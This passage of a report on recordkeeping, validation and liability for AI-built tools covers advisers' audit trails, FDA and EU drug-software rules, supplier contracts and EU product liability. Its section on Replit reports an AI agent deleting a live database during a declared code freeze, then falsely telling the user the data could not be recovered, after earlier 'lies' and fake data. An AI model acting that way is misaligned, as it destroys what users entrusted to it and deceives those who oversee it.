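| FINRA's 2026 report | Broker-dealers | Logs of prompts and outputs, and the model version | Suggestion, though the rules it refers to are binding |

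As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether a prompt is itself a record. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether a prompt resembles an internet search, which firms have not historically had to keep, or a message to a colleague, which Rule 17a-4 covers. Many firms were moving towards keeping prompts anyway.

For investment advisers, the lawyer Chris Stanley reads Rule 204-2 more narrowly. In his view, a summary of a client meeting that stays inside an AI tool has probably not been "sent" or "received", so the provision on written communications probably doesn't apply to it. By the same reasoning, the provision may not apply to an adviser's instructions to a coding assistant. Stanley still thinks advisers may want to keep such material in case of a complaint. In an article for Law360 (2026), the lawyer Theodore Edwards advises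 treating a record made by AI like the same record made by a person, and says advisers "may wish" to keep prompts, source documents and earlier drafts.

### How an audit trail for a built tool works

A useful audit trail connects each result a tool calculates, such as the amount a retired client can withdraw each year, to everything that produced it.

The first layer is the input data. The tool should save the figures it used, not just a link to their source, because an account balance or tax rate it looked up in March may be different in November. It should also save the adviser's assumptions, such as the expected return and the number of years the money must last.

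Some planning tools randomly simulate many possible market histories and report the share in which the money lasts. These tools should also save the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. If the true share is 85% and the tool runs 1,000 simulations, the result will typically vary by about √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. Without the seed, a second run might give 84% or 86% even if nobody had changed the code.

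The adviser also needs a record of the tool's code. Git gives each saved version an identifier, but the tool must also print that identifier on each plan. Otherwise the adviser may have no sure way to tell which version produced a given plan. The tool's outside software packages need fixed version numbers too, since an update to one of them can change a result.

The instructions given to the assistant, along with its name and version, help explain why the code looks as it does, but they can't replace a copy of the code, because the same instructions may produce a different program next time. An ordinary calculator runs without the assistant once it is finished, so its results don't depend on the assistant's version. A tool that calls a language model for every plan, however, needs a log of each prompt, each answer and the model version, which is the kind of log FINRA suggests. Even with that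 log, rerunning a prompt may produce a different answer.

An approval, like the handover record for a trader's prototype, should identify the software version and the tests that support the approval. When the adviser both built and approved the tool, a signature adds little. A list of test cases with expected and actual results is more useful because an outsider can repeat the tests.

The output layer of the audit trail is the document the client received. If the adviser edited the tool's draft before sending it, the trail should include both versions, so that nobody blames the software for a figure the adviser typed.

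Finally, the trail needs protection from later changes, including by the adviser, since anyone with full control of a Git history can rewrite it. One remedy is storage that nobody can overwrite. Another is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents and that changes if even one digit in the file changes. Keeping the hash beside the file offers little protection, because whoever alters the file can also replace the hash. If the adviser sends the hash to an outside IT company on the day of the plan, anyone can later check whether the file has changed, though this doesn't show that the plan was right.

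### A complaint in November about a plan from March

In this invented example, a client retires with $1 million and wants it to last 30 years, with withdrawals that keep up with inflation. The adviser expects the investments to grow by 3% a year after inflation. If P is the starting balance, r the annual return and n the number of years, the client can withdraw this amount at the end of each year:

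W = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With a 3% return, the answer is $51,019 in today's money. But the tool uses 5%, the expected return before inflation, and gives $65,051. In March 2026 the adviser emails that figure to the client without listing the assumptions, and the client starts withdrawing money in April. If the investments grow as the adviser expects, the money will run out in the 21st year.

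In November a second adviser tells the client that the withdrawals are far too high, and the client complains. The first adviser opens the tool, which an AI assistant has rewritten fourteen times since March, re-enters the client's details and gets $51,019. Without the tool's older versions, the adviser might conclude that the tool is fine and that somebody miscopied the original figure.

With a full audit trail, the adviser finds the version number on the March plan and runs that version on the saved data. It gives $65,051 again, so the tool was at fault. The adviser can then find which rewrite corrected it. If the result changed only once, the adviser can test a version near the middle to see which half contains the correction, then repeat this within that half. This finds the correction among the fourteen rewrites in at most four tests.

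Suppose the ninth rewrite, in June, corrected the rate. If the adviser had asked the assistant to "show all amounts in today's money", the assistant may have corrected the rate as part of a change in presentation, and the adviser may never have noticed the fault. If the adviser had asked it to "use the return after inflation", the adviser probably knew in June that earlier plans were wrong, yet let the client go on withdrawing too much for five months. The code and the figures could be identical in both cases, so only the record of instructions helps distinguish an unnoticed mistake from a failure to warn the client.

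Now suppose the tool existed only in a chat window, where the adviser pasted in clients' details and asked for changes. If the conversation survives, it may contain the March data and some of the code, though it may be hard to tell which code produced which plan. If the adviser has deleted it, the main evidence is the email. An expert could work backwards and find that a 5% return explains $65,051, but so does a 3% return on about $1,275,000, which could mean the tool had counted a holiday home as part of the portfolio. Without the old conversation, any explanation the assistant gave today would also be a guess.

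| Question | With saved versions and logs | With only the email |
|---|---|---|
| What did the adviser tell the client? | $65,051 a year | $65,051 a year |
| Which figures did the tool use? | $1 million, 5% and 30 years | Account statements may confirm the balance, but not the rate |
| What went wrong? | The March version used the return before inflation | Several explanations fit |
| When did the fault disappear? | At the ninth rewrite, in June | Unknown |
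| Did the adviser know? | The June instruction is strong evidence | Unknown, unless other messages mention it |
| Who else received a wrong plan? | Every client whose plan came from a faulty version | The adviser must recalculate every plan |

The last question matters most to other clients. Edwards recommends that advisers have policies for identifying everyone affected by a faulty AI tool, correcting the problem and documenting what they did. With version numbers on the plans, an adviser could identify those people in a few minutes.

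Even complete records may not be kept long enough. If the adviser's financial year is the calendar year, Rule 204-2 requires the adviser to keep the March email until the end of 2031. A broker-dealer could discard it in March 2029. The client's money would run out around 2047, so a client who noticed the mistake only then might find no records.

### Whether the rules cover how a tool was made

The adviser in this example could keep every record that Rule 204-2 clearly requires and still be unable to explain the $65,051. The adviser must keep the email because it is a communication about advice, but no provision explicitly requires the adviser to keep the code, the test results or the instructions to the assistant. This supports the view that the rules require records of a tool's output but seldom of how the tool was built.

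The audit-trail option in Rule 17a-4 tracks changes to a record after the firm creates it. If a broker-dealer had sent the plan, a complete audit trail could prove that nobody had altered the document since March, but it wouldn't show why the tool chose 5%.

Rule 204-2 has an exception for investment performance. If an adviser sends anyone outside the firm a figure for the return on a managed account, a portfolio or recommended securities, the adviser must keep the working papers needed to support or demonstrate the calculation. This could apply to a tool like Witham's if a client proposal included a portfolio's past return. Even then, the adviser may not have to keep the code, because a worksheet showing the data and the formula might be enough. For managed accounts, complete account statements and the necessary worksheets satisfy the rule. The exception probably doesn't cover a withdrawal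 plan that gives only an annual amount.

Rule 17a-4 comes closer to requiring a history of the software itself. Broker-dealers must keep the reports they use to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months, or be able to reproduce them on request. If a firm relies on reproducing them and has since changed the system, it may have to explain each change that affected the reports. If the system can no longer reproduce a report in any form, the firm must supply the settings that generated it. The alert-ranking script could fall under this provision at a broker-dealer if its daily list counted as such a report. But a firm that saves each list would apparently not need the history of changes.

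Messages between employees may also preserve part of a tool's history. If one employee of a broker-dealer emails another to ask for a different return assumption, the firm has to keep the email. If the employee types the same request into a coding assistant, it is unresolved whether the firm has to keep the prompt. If regulators decide that a prompt is like a message to a colleague, broker-dealers would have to keep much of the record of how their staff build tools. Investment advisers might not, because Rule 204-2 covers only communications on certain subjects, such as investment advice, and a request to rearrange a screen is unlikely to qualify.

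The claim is therefore right about most tools, with exceptions that depend on what a tool produces. Other duties partly make up for this. Edwards argues that an adviser's duty of care to clients includes understanding AI tools, testing them and being able to explain in plain English what they do. An adviser with no record of the March version would struggle to show that they had met this duty, even if they had broken no record-keeping rule.

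The code of a small calculator takes almost no space to save, but a requirement to keep everything would also cover inputs and prompts. These can contain clients' private details, and firms would have to protect every extra copy. In May 2026 two advisers' trade groups, the Investment Company Institute and the Investment Adviser Association, asked the SEC to modernise the current rule, partly because AI adds to the amount and variety of data that firms generate.

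A narrower requirement would avoid much of that cost. Advisers could keep the inputs, code version and test results whenever a tool produces a figure that a client will act on, and hold them for as long as they keep the resulting advice. It is harder to let advisers choose whether to keep their instructions to the AI assistant, because those instructions may prove that an adviser knew about a fault. Drug makers have less discretion than advisers over the audit trails for their production data.

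## How drug makers and clinics must validate software that staff write

Drug makers must validate software before they use it to make or test medicines. This means documenting evidence that the software does what it is meant to do. The same rule applies to a commercial product and to a program that a laboratory analyst builds in an afternoon. Clinics face looser rules, which mostly protect patients' privacy, unless a tool counts as a medical device.

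### Testing a program without reading its code

In an invented example, an analyst at a US tablet maker asks an AI coding assistant for a program to record potency tests. Each batch must contain between 95.0% and 105.0% of the dose on the label. The analyst types in a result, and the program marks the batch pass or fail.

To validate the program, the firm writes down what it should do, tests each requirement and keeps the results. Results close to the limits make better tests, because almost any version of the program would correctly pass a batch at 100% and fail one at 90%. For example, 94.96% rounds to 95.0%, the lower limit, so the program will pass that batch if it rounds before comparing and fail it otherwise. If the analyst never mentioned rounding, the assistant made that choice for the firm. The tests should also include likely mistakes, such as an empty field or 9.5 typed in place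 of 95.

The analyst can do all of this without reading code, so validation suits vibe coding better than one might expect, though it still depends on someone thinking of the right cases to test.

### What the US rule on electronic records requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has rules for electronic records in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 11.10, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), covers systems in which the people responsible for the records also control who has access. The table applies the section's main paragraphs to the potency program.

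| Paragraph of section 11.10 | What it requires | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Validation, including the ability to detect invalid or altered records | Keep written test results, including a test in which someone tampers with a stored figure |
| (b), (c) | Complete copies for inspectors, and records that stay retrievable | Check that old results remain readable after the program changes |
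| (d), (g) | Access for authorised people only | Give each person a login and limit who can change a result |
| (e) | Secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails | Have the program log every entry, change and deletion |
| (f) | Checks on the order of steps, where appropriate | Block the release of a batch that has no result |
| (i) | Suitable education, training and experience | Decide who is qualified to build, maintain and use the program |
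| (k) | Control over system documentation | Keep dated versions of the instructions for running and maintaining the program |

The audit trail in paragraph (e) matters because laboratories sometimes repeat tests. Suppose a batch is too weak, but each test has a 25% chance of passing it because of measurement error. If the program stores only the latest result, an analyst can repeat the test until the batch passes. The chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.75^3, or about 58%. If the analyst stops at the first pass, the record shows only that test and none of the failures before it.

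Under paragraph (e), a change "shall not obscure previously recorded information", so the failed results must stay visible. The firm must also keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. An assistant asked to store "the result" for each batch could reasonably write a program that overwrites the previous result, and the analyst might find this convenient because it keeps the screen tidy.

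Paragraph (k) goes further than the recordkeeping rules for financial advisers, because it requires a dated history of how the system's documentation developed. But it doesn't mention the code or the instructions a builder gave an AI assistant. A firm could keep every edition of the user manual and still lose the version of the program it ran in March. Paragraph (a) partly makes up for this, because a firm needs to know which version it tested to show "consistent intended performance".

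### Whether a builder who cannot read code is qualified

Paragraph (i) requires a firm to determine that people who develop, maintain or use these systems "have the education, training, and experience to perform their assigned tasks". None of the bank rules in earlier sections addresses the builder's competence as directly.

On a strict reading, the analyst does not meet the requirement. The paragraph refers to persons, so the developer of the potency program is the analyst rather than the assistant. The analyst has no training in software development and could not say how the program stores a result.

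A more lenient reading is based on the words "assigned tasks". The paragraph doesn't mention a degree or an ability to read code. An analyst who knows how potency tests work is well qualified to write the requirements and choose the test cases. If the firm assigns those tasks to the analyst and the code to an engineer, both can meet the standard. BaFin's guidance for German financial firms supports a similar division.

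Somebody at the firm needs to know enough to find out what the assistant decided where the analyst's request was incomplete. The request didn't specify whether to round before comparing or whether to keep failed results, so the assistant had to decide both. The builder could also argue that ordinary language is simply the next programming language, one the analyst already speaks, and that hardly anyone reads the machine instructions a compiler produces from a programmer's code either. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and the code it translates already settles what the program should do.

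The lenient reading is therefore more practical, but it doesn't allow a firm to leave the whole job to the analyst. A firm that did so would have to explain why it considered the analyst qualified to develop a records system alone, and good results on a few tests would be weak evidence. It would also have to consider the qualifications of every colleague who might later ask an AI assistant to change the system, because paragraph (i) covers people who maintain a system too.

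### The drug maker whose AI agent never mentioned a rule

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company had relied on AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. It made homeopathic drugs, including products it labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes what investigators found when they inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025.

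They saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas. When open, the loading-bay door exposed the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The firm had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. It had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at high risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for making sure drugs meet the rules, had not ensured that anyone reviewed production records before the drugs went out.

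The firm told the investigators that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. The FDA cited the firm for a separate violation because it had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules, but did not object to the use of AI in itself.

Investigators also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation. Process validation, which is separate from software validation, requires a drug maker to show that its manufacturing process reliably gives the right result. The firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

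The FDA did not accept this as an excuse and cited the exchange as evidence of "overreliance on artificial intelligence". It also called the firm's written response to the inspection inadequate because it lacked supporting documents and evidence of corrective action. By then the firm had stopped making drugs and had promised to stop distributing them. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation.

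The firm had stopped production, but some of the drugs were still on sale and within their expiry dates, so the agency asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. It gave the firm 15 working days to respond to the letter and, without imposing a fine, warned that it could seize products or seek a court injunction if the firm failed to correct the violations.

Like the omissions in the spreadsheet experiments, the agent's failure was hard to spot. The owner could have read every document the agent wrote and found nothing wrong in them. Only someone who already knew the rules, or had looked them up elsewhere, would have noticed the failure.

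The FDA would probably have warned the firm about its dirty premises and untested drugs even without any AI, so the letter is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a well-run firm. The letter also doesn't cite Part 11. But it makes clear that a firm can't excuse a violation by blaming an AI agent's advice. The condition about clearing "any output" might also cover code, though the FDA's examples are procedures and specifications. If it does, a quality specialist would have to approve the potency program, and many quality specialists can't read code any better than the analyst can.

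The letter was the FDA's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Earlier ones dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), this one suggests that the agency now also looks at how companies use AI in manufacturing and quality work. The note says companies remain fully responsible for errors and omissions in what the AI produces.

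### Europe's draft rules for drug production software

In the European Union, inspectors judge drug makers against guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), of which Annex 11 covers computerised systems. In July 2025, the European Commission consulted on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI (*Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) working group drafted both texts with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates align their standards.

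Neither draft was final when the latest reports appeared. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. The EMA expected a final text by the end of 2026, but it was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The existing Annex 11 continues to apply in the meantime, and its Canadian edition, the Government of Canada's *Annex 11 to the good manufacturing practices guide*, already states that "the application should be validated".

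The revised draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* would require firms to write and approve requirements for any system they rely on in production. This would include systems they develop themselves and those they develop through repeated small changes, which is how most people work with an AI assistant. Each test would have to refer to a particular requirement or specification. An analyst who spent an afternoon trying out the potency program would not have validated it, even if it worked well, unless they could match what they tried to the firm's requirements.

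The draft also covers conditional approvals, like the one at JPMorgan that nobody followed up. A drug maker could start using an unfinished system only after a documented assessment found that its shortcomings would not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The validation report would have to state the condition, and the firm would have to follow up closely on the remaining work.

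A lone builder would have more trouble with the draft's version of segregation of duties, under which people who do production work should not have administrative privileges over the systems they use. The analyst who built the potency program enters results in it every day, but also runs it on their own computer and has complete control over it, including its audit trail. To comply, the firm would have to move the program somewhere the analyst cannot administer it. The IT department could do this fairly easily, but the analyst could then no longer fix a fault in five minutes.

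Audit trails would need to record who changed a figure, when and why, and the program would prompt for the reason at the time of the change. A colleague who took no part in the work would review the trail, normally before the firm released the batch. For the weak batch that was tested three times for potency, the reviewer would see two failures followed by a pass and could ask what justified the repeats.

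This is a lot of work for a program written in an afternoon. The draft lets firms match the effort to the risk, so a firm might reasonably do much less for a program that schedules equipment cleaning reminders than for one that decides whether a batch passes. Firms may also use other methods if they can prove that these give at least as much control. But the draft starts from the premise that every production system needs validation, whereas US bank regulators exclude many simple tools from their model guidance.

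### When the program itself contains AI

PIC/S's *Annex 22* would apply to models that learn from data, not to explicitly programmed software. The potency program compares a number with two limits, so it would fall under Annex 11 even if an AI assistant wrote every line. Under the US bank guidance, too, a tool's contents matter more than who wrote it.

The draft would rule out a program that sent each result to a language model and asked whether the batch should pass. It says generative AI "should not be used" in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a successful test gives less assurance that the program will work correctly later.

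Many who commented on the draft objected to banning a whole technology. Paris reports that they wanted regulators to consider what a firm uses a model for and how the firm controls it. The EMA is reassessing the ban, according to GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22*, and held a workshop for experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss safeguards. The critics have a point. A language model that suggests a classification for a specialist to check is less dangerous than one that releases batches, though how much less depends on how well the specialist checks.

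In his column for Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where checking failed. A European drug company built its own AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures or expected results. The tool read a description of each incident, asked a few questions and proposed a risk level, and the quality team approved every classification.

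Months later, a review sorted the classifications by site and found that one site had only low and medium risks. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The model scored incidents as less serious when words such as "sterile" were missing, so it rated some high-risk incidents too low.

Each classification had seemed plausible to the person who approved it, and reviewers could see the fault only by looking at the classifications together. If one deviation in ten were high-risk, the chance of finding none among 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so anyone who saw all 50 would have reason to be suspicious. The company now requires a formal assessment before it uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train the model.

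This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the blank-country fault in the alert-ranking script. The account is also relevant to the draft, which says a firm may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but should then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Bhandari thinks firms will find this monitoring harder than testing software because they have less practice at it.

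### Tools that clinicians build for themselves

Doctors have started to build more ambitious software than the appointment calculator and seed inventory described earlier. In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, a general practitioner describes making ten apps without writing any code. One helps patients prepare a checklist before an appointment, another sends health tips to their phones, and a third checks whether a doctor's management plan fits clinical guidelines. The doctor tries something, tests it and fixes whatever doesn't work, and compares this process to sculpting with digital clay.

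The cardiologist Michal Nedoszytko took seven days to build a platform for following up patients after appointments. Claude wrote the code and also runs inside the finished product. Anthropic, which supplies Claude, presents the project as a success in *postvisit.ai* (2026), a page for a talk at its own conference. The talk's topics nevertheless include "why engineers matter more, not less".

A doctor can build a good tool by trial and error, but that isn't validation in the drug industry's sense, because it doesn't begin with written requirements or leave a record of what the doctor tested. Ong and colleagues recommend formal validation for clinicians' tools that handle identifiable data, though their scheme isn't binding.

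The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US federal law on health privacy, requires hospitals and clinics to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. An app that stores patients' details but doesn't log who opens them would make this requirement, called audit controls, hard to meet.

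An AI-built app may also pass data to companies the clinic has never dealt with, because the assistant chose the database and other services. *Vibe-Coded Healthcare Apps* (Usichenko, 2026) recommends first mapping where patient data goes, then signing an agreement with every supplier that handles it. Usichenko works for a software company and has an interest in making the task look demanding, but a doctor who can't read the code would struggle to draw that map without help.

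HIPAA's audit controls cover privacy and security, not whether a tool gives the right answer. An app could log every visitor correctly and still show a doctor a follow-up interval of 16 weeks instead of 4. HIPAA has little to do with a tool like the eye clinic's calculator, which holds no patient data, but a patient could lose their sight if the calculator gives the wrong interval.

### When a home-made tool becomes a medical device

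Medical device law addresses whether a tool works. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whatever the program's size or the maker's job title. A program that reads scans for signs of cancer is very likely a device, but one that schedules staff is not.

Tools that advise doctors are harder to classify. US law excludes some of them from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exclusion covers only software that supports professionals, so it doesn't apply when a doctor sends the same recommendations straight to patients.

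Suppose a US doctor built an app to check treatment plans against guidelines. The app could show the relevant guideline and the patient facts it had used, so that another doctor could judge whether its objection to a plan made sense. The case for calling it a medical device would be stronger if it showed only "does not comply", because the other doctor would have to trust the result.

Even the better version might quote the guideline correctly on the screen while its code applies a different threshold, perhaps from an earlier edition. A doctor who compared the patient's figures with the quoted text would notice a false objection. But if the app wrongly raised no objection, the doctor would have nothing on the screen to check.

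Adding features can also bring a tool closer to being a medical device. An AI assistant would add a radiation dose calculation to the seed inventory at Memorial Sloan Kettering as readily as a new table column, so the clinic needs someone who will recognise that the calculation is a different kind of project.

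## What the supplier of the AI assistant answers for

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of an app it was building for the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Coding assistants have improved a great deal since then, and Lemkin's company, SaaStr, runs an online community for software entrepreneurs and isn't a regulated firm. The case is still useful because Replit publicly accepted that its product was at fault. With the alert-ranking script, a supplier could instead reply that the analyst never mentioned blank fields.

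### The deleted database

Lemkin was vibe coding a front end, the part of an app that users see and click on, for a database of business contacts. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but was still fairly positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025).

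On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports. When he questioned the agent, it called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and told him nobody could undo the deletion.

That last answer was wrong. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback, which returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had backups and a one-click restore. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the company apologised and introduced separate databases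 and safer rollbacks. With separate databases, an agent can work on a test copy without touching the live data.

The agent's apology was no more reliable as an explanation than its claim about recovery, because the same system generated both. A builder with nobody else to ask might have believed the data was gone and started again. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. A technical lock would have worked whatever the agent did. A nonprogrammer is unlikely to know how to add one, but Replit could build one into its platform for every customer.

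### What suppliers promise in their contracts

Because Replit could restore the data, the incident didn't show who would have paid for a permanent loss, which would depend largely on the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the commercial agreement Replit (2026) published in February all leave most of the risk with the customer. The table also uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's main services agreement, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026, so the table's second and third rows may be out of date for that company.

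| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the output | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to Replit's online guide |
| What the supplier promises about quality | Nothing; it supplies the service and its output "as is" | The service matches its documentation, but the output may be inaccurate | The platform matches its documentation |
| Most the supplier will pay | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees from the previous 12 months, for direct damages only |
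| Claims by outsiders that the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The last row describes an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim against the customer. If a programmer sues a bank because a script contains copied code, the supplier may have to defend the bank and pay the damages. The indemnity doesn't apply if one of the bank's customers sues because the script lost them money. Anthropic's indemnity also excludes copying claims that arise because the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' technology, and most useful tools involve some of both.

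Replit's agreement also requires the customer to defend Replit if an outsider claims that the customer's use of the platform harmed them. If a bank's customers sued Replit over a tool that a bank employee had built, the bank would have to pay for Replit's defence.

Replit's online guide divides the work most plainly, making Replit responsible for generating the code and the customer responsible for checking that it is correct and secure. The guide tells customers to "read what it wrote", particularly the parts of the agent's code that handle data and sign-ins. That is sensible advice for a programmer, but a builder who can't read code can't follow it. The guide also suggests asking the agent to write tests and explain its reasoning, which helps, but the builder is still relying on the system they are supposed to be checking.

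OpenAI makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task". Under terms like these, someone in Lemkin's position could argue that an agent isn't acting on his behalf when it does something he has forbidden. OpenAI's terms don't address that case.

### A $2 million loss under one of these caps

Suppose an employee at a US bank uses Claude to build a program that calculates interest on savings accounts. For months, the program overpays some customers and underpays others. The bank can't recover $900,000 of the overpayments, spends $400,000 correcting accounts, and loses $700,000 in profit when customers leave. Its total loss is $2 million.

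Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, which removes the $700,000 from the bank's claim. Anthropic might argue that some of the remaining $1.3 million is indirect too. Even if the bank wins that argument, the terms let it recover its direct loss only up to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months.

| Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Most the bank could recover | Share of the $2 million |
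|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 0.06% |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | 3% |
| $3 million | $1.3 million | 65% |

The bank could recover even these amounts only if it had a valid claim. Anthropic doesn't promise that the output is accurate, and the bank has agreed to evaluate it before using it, so the bank would most likely recover nothing. An arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the dispute, or one in Dublin if the bank were in Europe.

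The limits apply only as far as the law allows, and a large bank may be able to negotiate a better contract. But if an employee builds the program on a personal account, the bank might have no contract with the supplier. Anthropic's commercial terms don't cover its consumer products, and an employee can't accept those terms for the bank without authority.

### What the new European directive covers

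Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so a bank's customer or a clinic's patient may have other grounds for a claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also called Directive 2024/2853, extends one of these grounds by classing software as a product, whether it runs on a computer or over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for certain harm even if it was not careless. The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

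The directive applies to products that enter the market or first go into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have to write it into national law by that date. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant progress in 13 of the 27 member states. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, according to an updated version of LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025).

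A bank can't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. An injured person's claim can pass to someone else, such as an insurer that has paid for the damage, but such a transfer doesn't let the bank claim for its own losses.

The directive also covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use for work even in part. The table applies these limits to EU versions of several cases.

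| What happens | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A clinic's calculator gives the wrong interval between eye injections, and a patient loses their sight | Yes, if the calculator is defective |
| An adviser's tool sets a client's withdrawals too high, and the savings run out | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A home-made hospital app exposes a patient's records | No, though privacy law may provide a claim |
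| An AI agent deletes a company's contact database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if the agent is defective and they can't get the photographs back for free |

For banks and advisers, the exclusion of purely financial loss matters most, because money is usually what their customers lose. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), discussing agents that companies sell under their own brand, reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive would make the seller liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The customer may still have a claim against the bank under a contract or national law, which the directive does not change.

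### Who counts as the manufacturer

The clinic in the first example would probably be liable to the patient. Under the directive, manufacturers include anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", so the clinic can count as one without selling the calculator or giving it to anyone.

The liability of the assistant's supplier is harder to determine. If the finished tool sends each patient's details to a language model, the model is arguably a component of the tool, and a component's manufacturer can be liable as well. If the assistant only wrote the code, the supplier could point to the directive's preamble, which excludes "the mere source code of software" because it is information. The patient could answer that the defective product is the assistant itself, which is software. No court has had the chance to rule on these arguments under the new rules.

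A supplier could also argue that, as the maker of a component, it isn't liable for a defect that results from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For a vibe-coded tool, those instructions are presumably the builder's prompts. The supplier might blame the request if the clinician asked for an interval in months and the code divided weeks by four, but the defence would be much weaker if the clinician asked for weeks and got the wrong number. A saved conversation could therefore determine how the clinic and the supplier share the cost.

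The patient can be paid before that argument is settled, because each liable company may have to pay the full amount. A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely. Faegre Drinker notes that drafts in Sweden and Finland drop the word "excessive", which would make the patient's case even easier to prove.

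Under EU law, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so Anthropic's 12-month cap would make no difference to a patient who sued the company successfully. The cap might still limit what the clinic could recover from Anthropic, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. EU law lets a company that has paid a victim seek a contribution from others who are liable, but leaves the details to national law. If the clinic paid €500,000 and then claimed half from Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the cap applied.

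### When a bank becomes the provider of its own AI system

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

In credit scoring, one firm can be both deployer and provider. A bank that buys a scoring system and uses it to decide on loans is a deployer. If an employee builds the system with an AI assistant and the bank uses it the same way, the bank has developed it too. By Orrick's description, that would also make the bank the provider, even if it never offered the system to anyone else. The assistant's supplier developed a general tool for writing code, so it wouldn't become the provider of every scoring system built with it.

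The bank would first have to decide whether its tool was an AI system. As with the American guidance on models, that probably depends on how the tool works, not on who wrote it. A program that learns from past loans is therefore more likely to qualify than one that adds up fixed points.

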